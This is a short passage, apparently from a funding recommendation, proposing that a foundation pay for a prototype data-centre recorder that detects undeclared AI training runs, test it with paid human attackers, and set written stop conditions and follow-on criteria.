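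The foundation has good reason to fund a first stage, perhaps $3 million for a prototype recorder in one willing company's data centre and a year of attacks by people who earn a bonus for getting an undeclared training run past it. It should commit in writing to stop if the attackers still succeed after three redesigns. If the attackers fail, the next payment could depend on an export regulator or a foreign data centre agreeing to use the recorder. If nobody agrees, the device has no user, and the foundation should keep the designs and spend the remaining money on whistleblowers.
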